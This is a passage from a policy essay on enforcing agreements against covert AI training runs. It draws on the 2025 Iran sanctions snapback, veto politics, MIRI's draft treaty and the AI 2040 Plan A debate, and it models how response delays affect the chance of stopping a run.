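3. Within ten days the Council's president had to submit a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
4. If the Council did not adopt such a resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions returned.

The draft in the third step needed nine votes and no veto, like any other substantive resolution. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could therefore veto it, but one that wanted to protect Iran could not use its veto to stop them from returning. Just Security, a legal analysis site, calls this a "veto-proof path" to restoring the sanctions.

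### The 30 days in 2025

On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) started the “snapback” process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), they had offered Iran an extension of the agreement if it restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but in their view Iran had not engaged with the offer.

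South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required draft on 8 September. Two days later Grossi announced an agreement with Iran on resuming inspections, but it set Iran no deadlines, and the E3 apparently did not think it met their concerns. The draft needed nine votes in favour to pass, but on 19 September it received four, with nine against, as Mishra (2025) reported for the UN's news service. A Russian and Chinese draft, which would have delayed the sanctions' return until April 2026, failed a week later by the same margin. The sanctions returned on schedule on 27 September, New York time.

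Nobody had to use a veto because only four members voted to continue sanctions relief, too few under any rule. The mechanism meant that the E3 did not need a new sanctions resolution, which nine members might have supported but Russia or China could have blocked.

The legal procedure took 30 days, but the dispute had lasted for years. The E3 (2025) said that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019, and they had opened the agreement's dispute procedure in January 2020. Even counting from the end of 2019, the 30 days were less than 2% of the time between the start of the violations and the return of the sanctions. By then Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit.

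The E3 had reasons to hold back. They could use snapback only once, and the threat gave them some influence over Iran until they carried it out. Iranian officials had also warned that Iran might respond by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The E3 probably acted when they did because their power to use snapback was about to expire. Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, so a notification after 18 September would have left less than the 30 days that the snapback process required.

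### What Russia and China object to

Russia and China say the sanctions never returned. In a joint letter with Iran on 2 September 2025, they called the notification "null and void". They argued that the E3 had sided with the United States after it left the agreement in 2018, had kept some national sanctions on Iran, and had not exhausted the other remedies before going to the Council. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, ending the Council's whole mandate on Iran. The E3 and most other members reply that the notification was valid and that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have lapsed.

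The wording of the resolution supports the E3 on the main point, because a participating state only had to notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. The Russian and Chinese argument that a state should not enforce a bargain it has broken is serious in principle, but France denies having broken it, and the resolution did not require the notifying state to have kept its own commitments.

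The effect of a snapback notification depends heavily on whether other governments accept it, as an earlier attempt showed. In a letter that the UN (2020) circulated, the United States claimed that the resolution gave it a fixed right to trigger snapback even though it had left the agreement. Most of the Council, including the E3, disagreed and carried on as before. In 2025 most members accepted the notification but two powerful ones did not, so only some countries treated the sanctions as restored.

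### How far governments have applied the sanctions since

Formally, every UN member must again embargo arms sales to Iran, refuse it missile technology and freeze certain assets. The European Union restored its own sanctions within two days, but countries that share the Russian and Chinese view have no reason to do the same.

The Council's bodies for checking compliance have hardly worked. Resolution 1737 set up a committee of Council members to oversee the sanctions, and Resolution 1929 added a panel of experts in June 2010 to investigate breaches. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Arab News, September 2026) reported that the committee had not met in the year since its return. It has no chair, and it can report to the Council only by consensus. Russia and China opposed an American request to update the list of sanctioned people and companies,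 and rejected eight candidates for the panel.

On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the panel monitoring the Iran sanctions for another year. The Council had never approved the panel's members, according to Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*. Under snapback, a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning, but it could still block their enforcement. The British ambassador, quoted in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), insisted that the sanctions remained "fully in force".

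Because Security Council members could not agree on who should lead the Iran committee, they appointed no chairs for the Council's other committees either. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) describes how successive monthly presidents have had to act as caretakers to keep urgent business moving.

The United States says that Russia has broken the restored arms embargo on Iran. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports the US claim that Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. A VOA editorial, which gives the US government's view, says Russia also sent attack helicopters in January 2026. These are accusations by one party to the dispute, and without a panel the UN has no body to investigate them. The United States now wants a monitoring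 group outside the Council, like the one a group of countries created for North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN panel on that country in 2024.

The sanctions haven't produced an effective response so far either. The IAEA still can't verify what happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. It is impossible to judge what the sanctions might have achieved by themselves, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026 and an American blockade of Iranian ports followed. Iran's position hasn't changed. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* describes a letter of 2 December 2026 in which Iran again told the UN that the resolution had ended for good.

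### Which violations institutions punish

A 2022 study in the *Nonproliferation Review* compared cases under the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty to explain why some violations lead to punishment and others only to talks. It found that the scale of the violation and the identity of the violator mattered most.

Other states followed the treaty's enforcement steps after a large violation, but after a small one they consulted and cooperated with the violator, whatever the treaty required. The violator's identity was crucial in every case. The study describes the permanent members of the Security Council and their allies as "fundamentally impervious to punitive measures".

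The cases are few, and it is sometimes hard to tell whether an institution was lenient because of the violation itself or because of the violator's power or alliances. When South Korea's undeclared enrichment experiments came to light in 2004, the IAEA's Board did not refer the country to the Security Council. Either the tiny quantities involved or South Korea's alliance with the United States could explain that decision. The United States and Russia both missed the April 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, and the other parties to the convention let them finish late under extra reporting. Libya also missed the deadline and got the same terms, which suggests that the leniency was not a privilege of powerful states.

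The larger cases show more clearly how permanent members of the Security Council protect themselves and their allies. Russia repeatedly vetoed Council action over chemical attacks in Syria, its ally, and in 2017 its vetoes ended the international investigation that had been assigning blame. Iraq had no such ally to protect it in 1991, and the Council imposed an intrusive programme of inspection and disarmament on it. The prospect of a veto can also keep a case from reaching the Council. The Biological Weapons Convention lets any party complain to the Council about a violation, but the United States never lodged a complaint about Sverdlovsk, which the Soviet Union could have blocked.

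### If the suspect is the United States or China

The United States and China are both permanent members of the UN Security Council. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions, so either country could veto sanctions against itself. The other might win a procedural vote and present its evidence in public, as the United States has done over Iran. This could help it persuade allies but wouldn't stop any chips.

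The effect of scale that the study found would also help the violator. A run at two or three times the permitted compute could easily pass for a small, technical breach that calls for consultation. A small chemical weapons violation usually involves a small quantity of a weapon, but even a modest compute overrun may leave the violator with an AI model it can copy without limit.

The Security Council could be much more useful if the violator were a third country that neither the United States nor China wanted to protect. Both would then have the same interest in stopping the violation, and the other permanent members might go along. Acting against an ally of either country would be harder.

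Snapback would be difficult to apply to the two leaders, the United States and China. It worked as far as it did because Russia and China gave up their vetoes in advance over sanctions on another country. The United States and China would have to give up their vetoes over penalties on themselves. If either no longer liked the bargain, it could dispute the notification, as Russia and China did in 2025. A penalty that each could impose without the other's help would be harder to obstruct than sanctions that depend on a committee.

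The 30-day clock would also be too slow for many runs. If it started on the first day of a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000 H100s, the penalties would come a day after training ended. If 35 days of dispute resolution came first, training would end before the clock started. A 10^26 FLOP run on 10,000 H100s takes 289 days, which would leave time for the whole procedure if the accuser began it early enough, but a six-year delay in deciding to use it would outlast the run.

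### How MIRI's draft would handle a dispute

MIRI's draft agreement allows an appeal to the Security Council but relies on its own procedure, set out in Article XI. A party with a concern notifies the suspected party, the agreement's director-general and its Executive Council. The suspected party has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself, which MIRI concedes may be too long. A 10^24 FLOP run on 10,000 H100s that began when the message was sent would be half finished by the deadline for acknowledging the message.

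If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for help. The Council can share what it knows, hold closed technical sessions, or order a challenge inspection under Article X. If it then finds a violation, it has four main options:

- It can require more monitoring or restrict the violator's AI activities.
- It can require the violator to give up AI hardware.
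- It can call for sanctions.
- It can recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures that range from sabotage to military force.

The second option comes closest to an effective response, since a state without chips can't train AI models. But Article XI sets no deadline for the Council to reach a finding or act on one. The draft refers to a timeline of hours and days, but the only two fixed limits in this article apply to the suspected party.

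The Council's make-up is a more serious obstacle. The consensus rule would let the United States or China block a finding against itself as well as an inspection. Each would have the equivalent of its Security Council veto, and at first the Council would have no other members to outvote it even on procedure.

Article XII offers a way around a deadlock. Any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the agreement may take Protective Actions without asking the Council first. The party may sabotage the project through computer networks, seize its chips, or destroy them by military force. The target does not have to be a party to the agreement.

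The draft treats force as a last resort. Except in emergencies, trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, must spare civilians where practical, and must not seek territory or regime change. The acting state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, either at the start or as soon as security permits. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

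An exception for "time-sensitive situations" would probably cover most covert training runs, because sanctions take longer to work than the runs take to finish. A state could therefore attack within days of obtaining evidence. This would be a shorter delay than under any existing treaty, but it would let one government act on its own judgement of the evidence. The US government, for example, would have judged that its 2003 case against Iraq met a standard of credible evidence.

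The standard also leaves room for argument about intent, because the activity must be "aimed at" superintelligence. Training a model above 10^24 FLOP is not enough by itself, and a suspected state could say that it wanted only a better model for medicine or military planning.

MIRI bases the right to strike first on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would deny that a training run is an armed attack, or that an attack is imminent while the run is going on. MIRI thinks the danger justifies a broader reading, and argues that states would act anyway, so it is better to agree on limits. That argument has some merit, since no treaty clause has prevented the strikes on Iran. But including the right in a treaty could also give states a pretext for attacks with other motives.

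The draft asks the Executive Council to review each action afterwards for necessity, proportionality and choice of target. Because the Council decides by consensus, an attacker that sat on it could block a ruling against itself. If the country it had attacked was the other member, that country could block a ruling clearing the attacker.

The precedents MIRI cites for Protective Actions are UN sanctions, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and air strikes in 1998 and 2025, all against Iran or Iraq. Neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, as the United States and China do. A promise not to treat an attack on a data center as a provocation would be hard to rely on during the attack.

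## Shortening the whole sequence

A government could complete each stage of a response fairly quickly and still be too late to stop a covert training run. Suppose it takes 14 days to confirm the intelligence, 14 to reach agreement internally, 7 to bring in allies, 7 to confront the violator and 30 to get an international body to act. These durations are assumptions, since there is no AI training treaty, and most are optimistic compared with past disputes.

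| Stage | Assumed days | Running total | What a past case took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 14 | 14 | About five months after the first press report on Sverdlovsk |
| Internal agreement | 14 | 28 | Six months after the arrest of Arshed Pervez |
| Consultation of allies | 7 | 35 | Almost five years for NATO to endorse the 9M729 finding |
| Confrontation | 7 | 42 | About four years until construction stopped at Krasnoyarsk |
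| Institutional action | 30 | 72 | 30 days for snapback in 2025, after years of dispute |

The response lag, *L*, is 72 days. If the violator gets its benefit when training ends, the first signal must come at least 72 days earlier for the response to arrive in time. For a 145-day run (5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s), the signal must come by day 73. For a 29-day run (10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s), it must come at least 43 days before training starts, when there may be nothing to find except missing chips or an unexplained building.

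The total also assumes that no stage overruns. If each stage has an 80% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.8^5, or 33%. Real overruns probably aren't independent, because weak evidence that slows the analysts will also slow the ministers and allies.

### Overlapping stages and an early halt

A government can start one stage before finishing the previous one. If officials and allies follow the evidence as it comes in, the first three stages can all begin on the day of the first signal, and the longest of them takes 14 days. If the government then confronts the violator and goes to the international body on the same day, the 7 days of confrontation fall within the 30 days of institutional action. The response comes after 14 + 30 = 44 days, even though each stage takes as long as before. The schedule is also less fragile, because the allies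 could take twice as long as assumed without delaying the response.

An interim halt needs less evidence, so it could come even sooner. Suppose analysts need 10 days for a preliminary assessment, the government and its closest allies take 3 to approve the request, and the suspected state takes 7 to comply. Training would then stop on day 20. The international body wouldn't decide until day 44, so the halt would have to last at least 24 days. If the suspected state refused, the lag would go back to 44 days.

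The table gives the latest point at which the first signal could come, counting from the start of training.

| Length of run | Stages in sequence (72 days) | Overlapping stages (44 days) | Early halt (20 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 289 days | Day 217 | Day 245 | Day 269 |
| 145 days | Day 73 | Day 101 | Day 125 |
| 29 days | 43 days before training | 15 days before training | Day 9 |
| 3 days | 69 days before training | 41 days before training | 17 days before training |

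If there is no signal of a 29-day training run until it has started, only the early halt can interrupt it, and only if the signal comes in the first nine days.

Overlapping the stages has drawbacks. When they run in sequence, allies never hear about a suspicion that the analysts disprove. If one first signal in ten turns out to be real, a government that consults its allies from the first day will bring them nine false alarms for every real violation, and each one is another chance for a leak. Overlap can also weaken the stages as checks on each other. A minister who has told three foreign governments about a suspicion on day 2 may not want to hear on day 12 that it was wrong. A review on a fixed date by officials who took no part in the early consultations might help.

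### What speed is worth

First signals will not arrive on a schedule. Suppose they come at random but at a constant rate, so that a covert run gives its first signal after 100 days on average. (The figure is arbitrary, since there are no data from which to estimate it.) The chance that *t* days pass without a signal is then exp(−*t*/100). To stop a run of length *T* with a response lag of *L*, the signal has to arrive in the first *T* − *L* days, so the chance of stopping the run is

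1 − exp(−(*T* − *L*)/100)

if *L* is less than *T*, and zero otherwise.

| Length of run | *L* = 72 days | *L* = 44 days | *L* = 20 days | *L* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 289 days | 89% | 91% | 93% | 94% |
| 145 days | 52% | 64% | 71% | 77% |
| 29 days | 0% | 0% | 9% | 25% |
| 3 days | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Cutting the lag from 72 days to 20 adds almost 20 percentage points for the 145-day run but less than five for the 289-day run, which the other governments would probably have stopped anyway. For the 145-day run, each day saved adds less as the lag gets shorter, from about half a point at 72 days to about 0.3 points at 20 days.

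Better detection can help more than a faster response. If the average wait for a signal fell from 100 days to 50 and the lag stayed at 72 days, the chance of stopping the 145-day run would rise to 77%. Cutting the lag to 20 days instead would raise it to 71%, and doing both would raise it to 92%. With a 72-day lag, the 29-day run would finish before any response, even if it were detected on the first day. With a 20-day lag, the average wait would still have to fall to 13 days to give an even chance of stopping that run.

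The chance of stopping the 29-day run is much higher if the violator can be detected before training starts. Suppose it spends a year hiding chips and preparing a site, and the agreement also prohibits these preparations. They may be harder to detect than training, so assume that the first signal takes 300 days on average over the whole project. The chance of stopping the run is then 66%, even with the full 72-day lag. Responding faster during training can't come close to that. But the gain disappears if the state hid its chips before the agreement and already has a working site.

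Speed also helps deterrence. By the arithmetic used earlier for Iklé's argument, a violator with a 52% chance of losing its gain expects to come out behind if losing it would also bring a further loss of about 0.9 times the gain. At 71%, a further loss of 0.4 times the gain is enough. At 9%, the chance for a 29-day run, the further loss would have to be more than ten times the gain, which few governments could credibly threaten.

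### Weaknesses of the model

Signals are unlikely to arrive at a constant rate, because construction and chip deliveries would produce clusters of them and the average wait would change as both sides learned. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a similar contest between states that hide nuclear programmes and those that look for them. The model subtracts the detectors' capability from the evaders' on an arbitrary scale. It starts at 20 − 50 = −30, a clear advantage for the detectors.

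In Allison and Herzog's model, the evaders' capability grows along a smooth curve, driven by commercial technology. Detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, for instance, led to wider inspection rights for the IAEA. If monitoring of AI developed the same way, the average wait for a signal might lengthen for years and then drop suddenly. Allison and Herzog present their model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast, and their numbers concern nuclear weapons.

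They also expect a sudden improvement in detection to make a state with a hidden programme pause, retreat or rush to finish. The formula above doesn't account for this, because it treats *T* as fixed. A violator that expected a response within 20 days could add chips and plan a shorter run.

Some projects might never produce a signal. If three in ten don't, the 52% chance of stopping a 145-day run falls to 36%, and the 71% chance falls to 50%.

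The lag will also vary from case to case. If half of all responses took 20 days and half took 124, the average would still be 72. But the chance of stopping the 145-day run would fall from 52% to 45%, because the slow responses would lower it by more than the fast ones would raise it. A government might therefore do better to prevent its worst delays than to shorten its fastest responses.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. If 200 innocent data centers each set off one every ten years, governments would face 20 a year, and they would probably make more mistakes if they responded in 20 days rather than 72. The percentages can help compare reforms, but they are not forecasts.

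### Agreeing on the consequences in advance

Much of the delay in past cases came from arguing about what to do, and governments could have most of that argument before anyone cheats. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set size, submit it to monitoring, and agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Daley points out that detecting a run after the violator has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training, a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as more inspections or the loss of reciprocal market access.

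With 14 days for confirmation and 7 for the challenge, the first consequences could arrive on day 21. The first step would need to be an inspection or a halt, because losing market access would not stop a run that was already under way. Trade penalties would be held back for a state that refused.

If the response is automatic, a broken sensor can set off the same consequences as a real violation. Suppose there are 500 declared data centers, one of which is training a prohibited model. An alarm system that catches 95% of real violations and wrongly accuses 1% of innocent sites each year will produce about five false alarms a year, and only 16% of its alarms will be genuine. Automatic penalties would mostly fall on innocent governments, which would be likely to retaliate, and each side could then accuse the other of breaking the agreement first. This is another reason to make the automatic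 step an inspection rather than a penalty.

Defining a breach in advance may also be hard enough to prevent an agreement. Daley recalls that in early 1963, during talks on a ban on all nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. There were other disagreements too, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

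He expects this problem to be worse with AI because its parts reinforce each other. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors can see. Domestic opponents of the agreement then have a reason to demand stricter monitoring, because doubts about compliance remain, and their demands increase the fear of spying. Better analysis can also make the problem worse, since someone who studies a data center's outages to check compliance also learns how reliable the country's computing is.

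Daley suggests that experts from both sides, along with chip makers and cloud companies, jointly test what monitoring can detect and what information it exposes. The scientists who did this for the test-ban treaty took two decades. He thinks AI would need short cycles that the parties can revise, and he does not claim that this would remove the politics. His whole argument assumes that neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, because a leading country that did expect one would have little reason to warn its rival.

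### Sabotage and attack

A state that acts alone can skip consulting allies, confronting the violator and going through the international body. This shortens the timetable to 28 days, or to 14 if the state makes its decision while the analysts are still working.

A 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, bases a theory of deterrence on the threat of unilateral sabotage. Under this theory, once governments understand what AI could do to their security, each will be prepared to sabotage a rival project that threatens it. If they all know this, they have little to gain by racing ahead. Unilateral action also works when a veto would block the alternatives, as in any case against the United States or China.

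In an essay on covert projects, MIRI expects that if leaders come to believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone, their response would roughly be to insist on monitoring other countries' AI infrastructure and to threaten to destroy it if refused. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint" and thinks it would be a strong deterrent.

The first objection to it is that the evidence may be too weak. Under the earlier rule for acting on uncertain evidence, a government should be at least 90% sure before attacking if a mistaken attack would do nine times as much harm as a missed violation. In the earlier example, it took three independent reports to pass 90%. A mistaken attack on a country with nuclear weapons could do far more than nine times as much harm as a missed violation.

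But the rule sets a very different threshold for a leader who shares MIRI's fears. If a missed violation would be as bad as a war, the threshold is 50%, and nearly half of the attacks launched at that level of confidence could hit innocent targets. Two governments with the same intelligence could reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. A suspected state would have trouble predicting what its accuser would do, which would weaken deterrence.

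Time pressure adds to the risk. A government that believes a run will end next week cannot wait for a third report. The suspected state might also mistake an ordinary hardware failure for sabotage and retaliate.

The attack might also fail. If the violator has copied the model elsewhere, destroying the chips will prevent further training but won't remove the model. Cyber sabotage usually requires access to the target that a state would have to obtain in advance, and a hidden site may have no outside connection. The threat of attack would also encourage violators to disperse their chips or put them underground, which would delay the first sign of a violation. Unilateral action may have a place as a last resort, but it is a bad way to make up for delays in the other stages.

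### Leaving time for clarification

The American scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the best-known argument for patience in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They thought states seldom break treaties deliberately, and that violations more often happen because the wording is unclear, the government lacks the means to comply, or it needs longer than expected to adapt. They therefore preferred discussion, shared information and practical help to sanctions, which are costly and which governments rarely apply well. Scholars call this the managerial school.

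The record of the American and Soviet treaty commissions gives it some support, since most of the questions raised there had technical answers. Good-faith disputes would probably be even more common under an AI agreement. Daley asks how inspectors should add up the compute in a run shared by several companies or countries, and when better training methods make a compute limit obsolete. A company might also break the limit without its government's knowledge. In that case, an early conversation could stop the run, while a public accusation might push the government into defending it.

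A deliberate violator would welcome the same conversation because it delays the response. Suppose each exchange of questions and answers takes five days, the time that MIRI's draft gives a party to explain itself. With a 72-day lag, three extra exchanges would reduce the chance of stopping a 145-day run from 52% to 44%. With a 20-day lag, one extra exchange would reduce the chance of stopping a 29-day run from 9% to 4%, and a second would reduce it to zero.

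The managerial approach would be much safer if the chips were switched off during the conversation. A state that had made an honest mistake would lose some computing time but avoid a public accusation, and a violator would gain nothing by delaying its answers. Like any halt, this would work better for declared data centers than for hidden ones.

Standing contacts could also shorten each exchange. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compared the relationship he envisions to the one between American and Soviet staffs during the Second World War. Hundreds of officials on each side would talk constantly, even while their governments spied on each other. A question about an odd power reading might then take an afternoon to settle, or much longer in a crisis, when political leaders would want to approve every answer.

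### Keeping hidden projects small

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has also proposed a way to make slow responses less dangerous. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China inspect nearly all of each other's chips. They let the declared stock of chips grow but restrict progress in algorithms, because a hidden project can obtain other people's algorithms more easily than their chips. A hidden project would then fall far behind the declared ones.

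The argument depends heavily on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The plan's median estimate for a hidden project, before allowing for detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents in a world with 200 million, or about 133 times fewer. If each further tenfold cut also slows research six times (an extrapolation from the project's figure), the hidden project would be about 45 times slower. An intelligence explosion that would take three months with all the world's chips would take the hidden project about 11 years. The scenario itself gives the project only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the same explosion would then take about 26 years.

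A response lag of 72 days hardly matters over 11 years. Even a six-year lag, like the one between the first 9M729 tests and the public accusation, would be short enough if the first signal came within the first five years. Governments could check the evidence twice and give the suspected state time to explain. But at the low end of the project's interval, the timescale is about three and a half years instead of 11, and a six-year lag would be far too long. A long timescale also doesn't help against a violator that wants only a single model, which it could train in days.

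Better algorithms could also undermine the strategy. MIRI cites early research in which about two thirds of recent innovations in AI needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A small hidden team might make such discoveries itself, though it would still need many chips to test whether they worked at full scale. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reply to a similar worry says that it appears to be rare for a sudden breakthrough to work with far less computing power than the leading projects use. Astral Codex Ten accepts that steady progress would eventually defeat the plan, because once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, too many people could be hiding one for any inspection system to work.

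Tom Davidson describes another danger of a large declared stock of chips in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If the agreement collapsed, every party would have far more chips than when it began, along with published but prohibited techniques. Davidson thinks a defector could gain a large advantage almost immediately by using them. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without the agreement. If AI is 99% likely to cause human extinction anyway, a faster race can add little risk, but if the likelihood is 10%, the race could make things much worse.

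The plan's solution is to build new data centers where the other side can destroy them. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman notes that this would put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. He objects that such vulnerable and valuable targets may tempt a government to strike first, or to destroy them during a false alarm. A government has time to think if its nuclear weapons can survive an attack, but not if it may lose its data centers at any moment. So although the strategy was supposed to make slow responses tolerable, it would still depend on a very fast one if the agreement broke down.

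The project could avoid some of this by limiting chips instead of algorithms. It lists that version as worth exploring and says it would be easier to enforce. But a smaller declared stock of chips would make any hidden project larger by comparison.

Friedman's main criticism is political. He thinks the plan confuses a shared fear of AI with a bargain that both countries would accept. China would gain access to research and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the United States kept its lead instead, Beijing would see the agreement as containment. He would start with narrower obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could take back.

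The plan's own contributors doubt that it will happen. Friedman reports that individual authors give it a 3% to 15% chance, while Rodriguez and Cox give a range of 5% to 20%. Friedman also cites the project's estimate that an agreement would have a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, which is a little over 6% a year if the risk is constant. If a hidden project needed 11 years, the agreement would have a roughly even chance of failing first.

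Someone would also have to decide what each alarm meant. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for describing monitoring and mutual threats in detail but including no real procedures for making decisions. One of the plan's contributors replied that governments would have to muddle through case by case, but with much better information than they have now, and that the project would welcome proposals for a better structure.

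Proceeding without a firm plan is risky when the deadline seems distant. Officials who believe they have ten years can treat a few thousand missing chips as a bookkeeping error and leave the question to their successors. If the hidden project turns out to be larger or more efficient than they assumed, much of the time to respond may already be gone.
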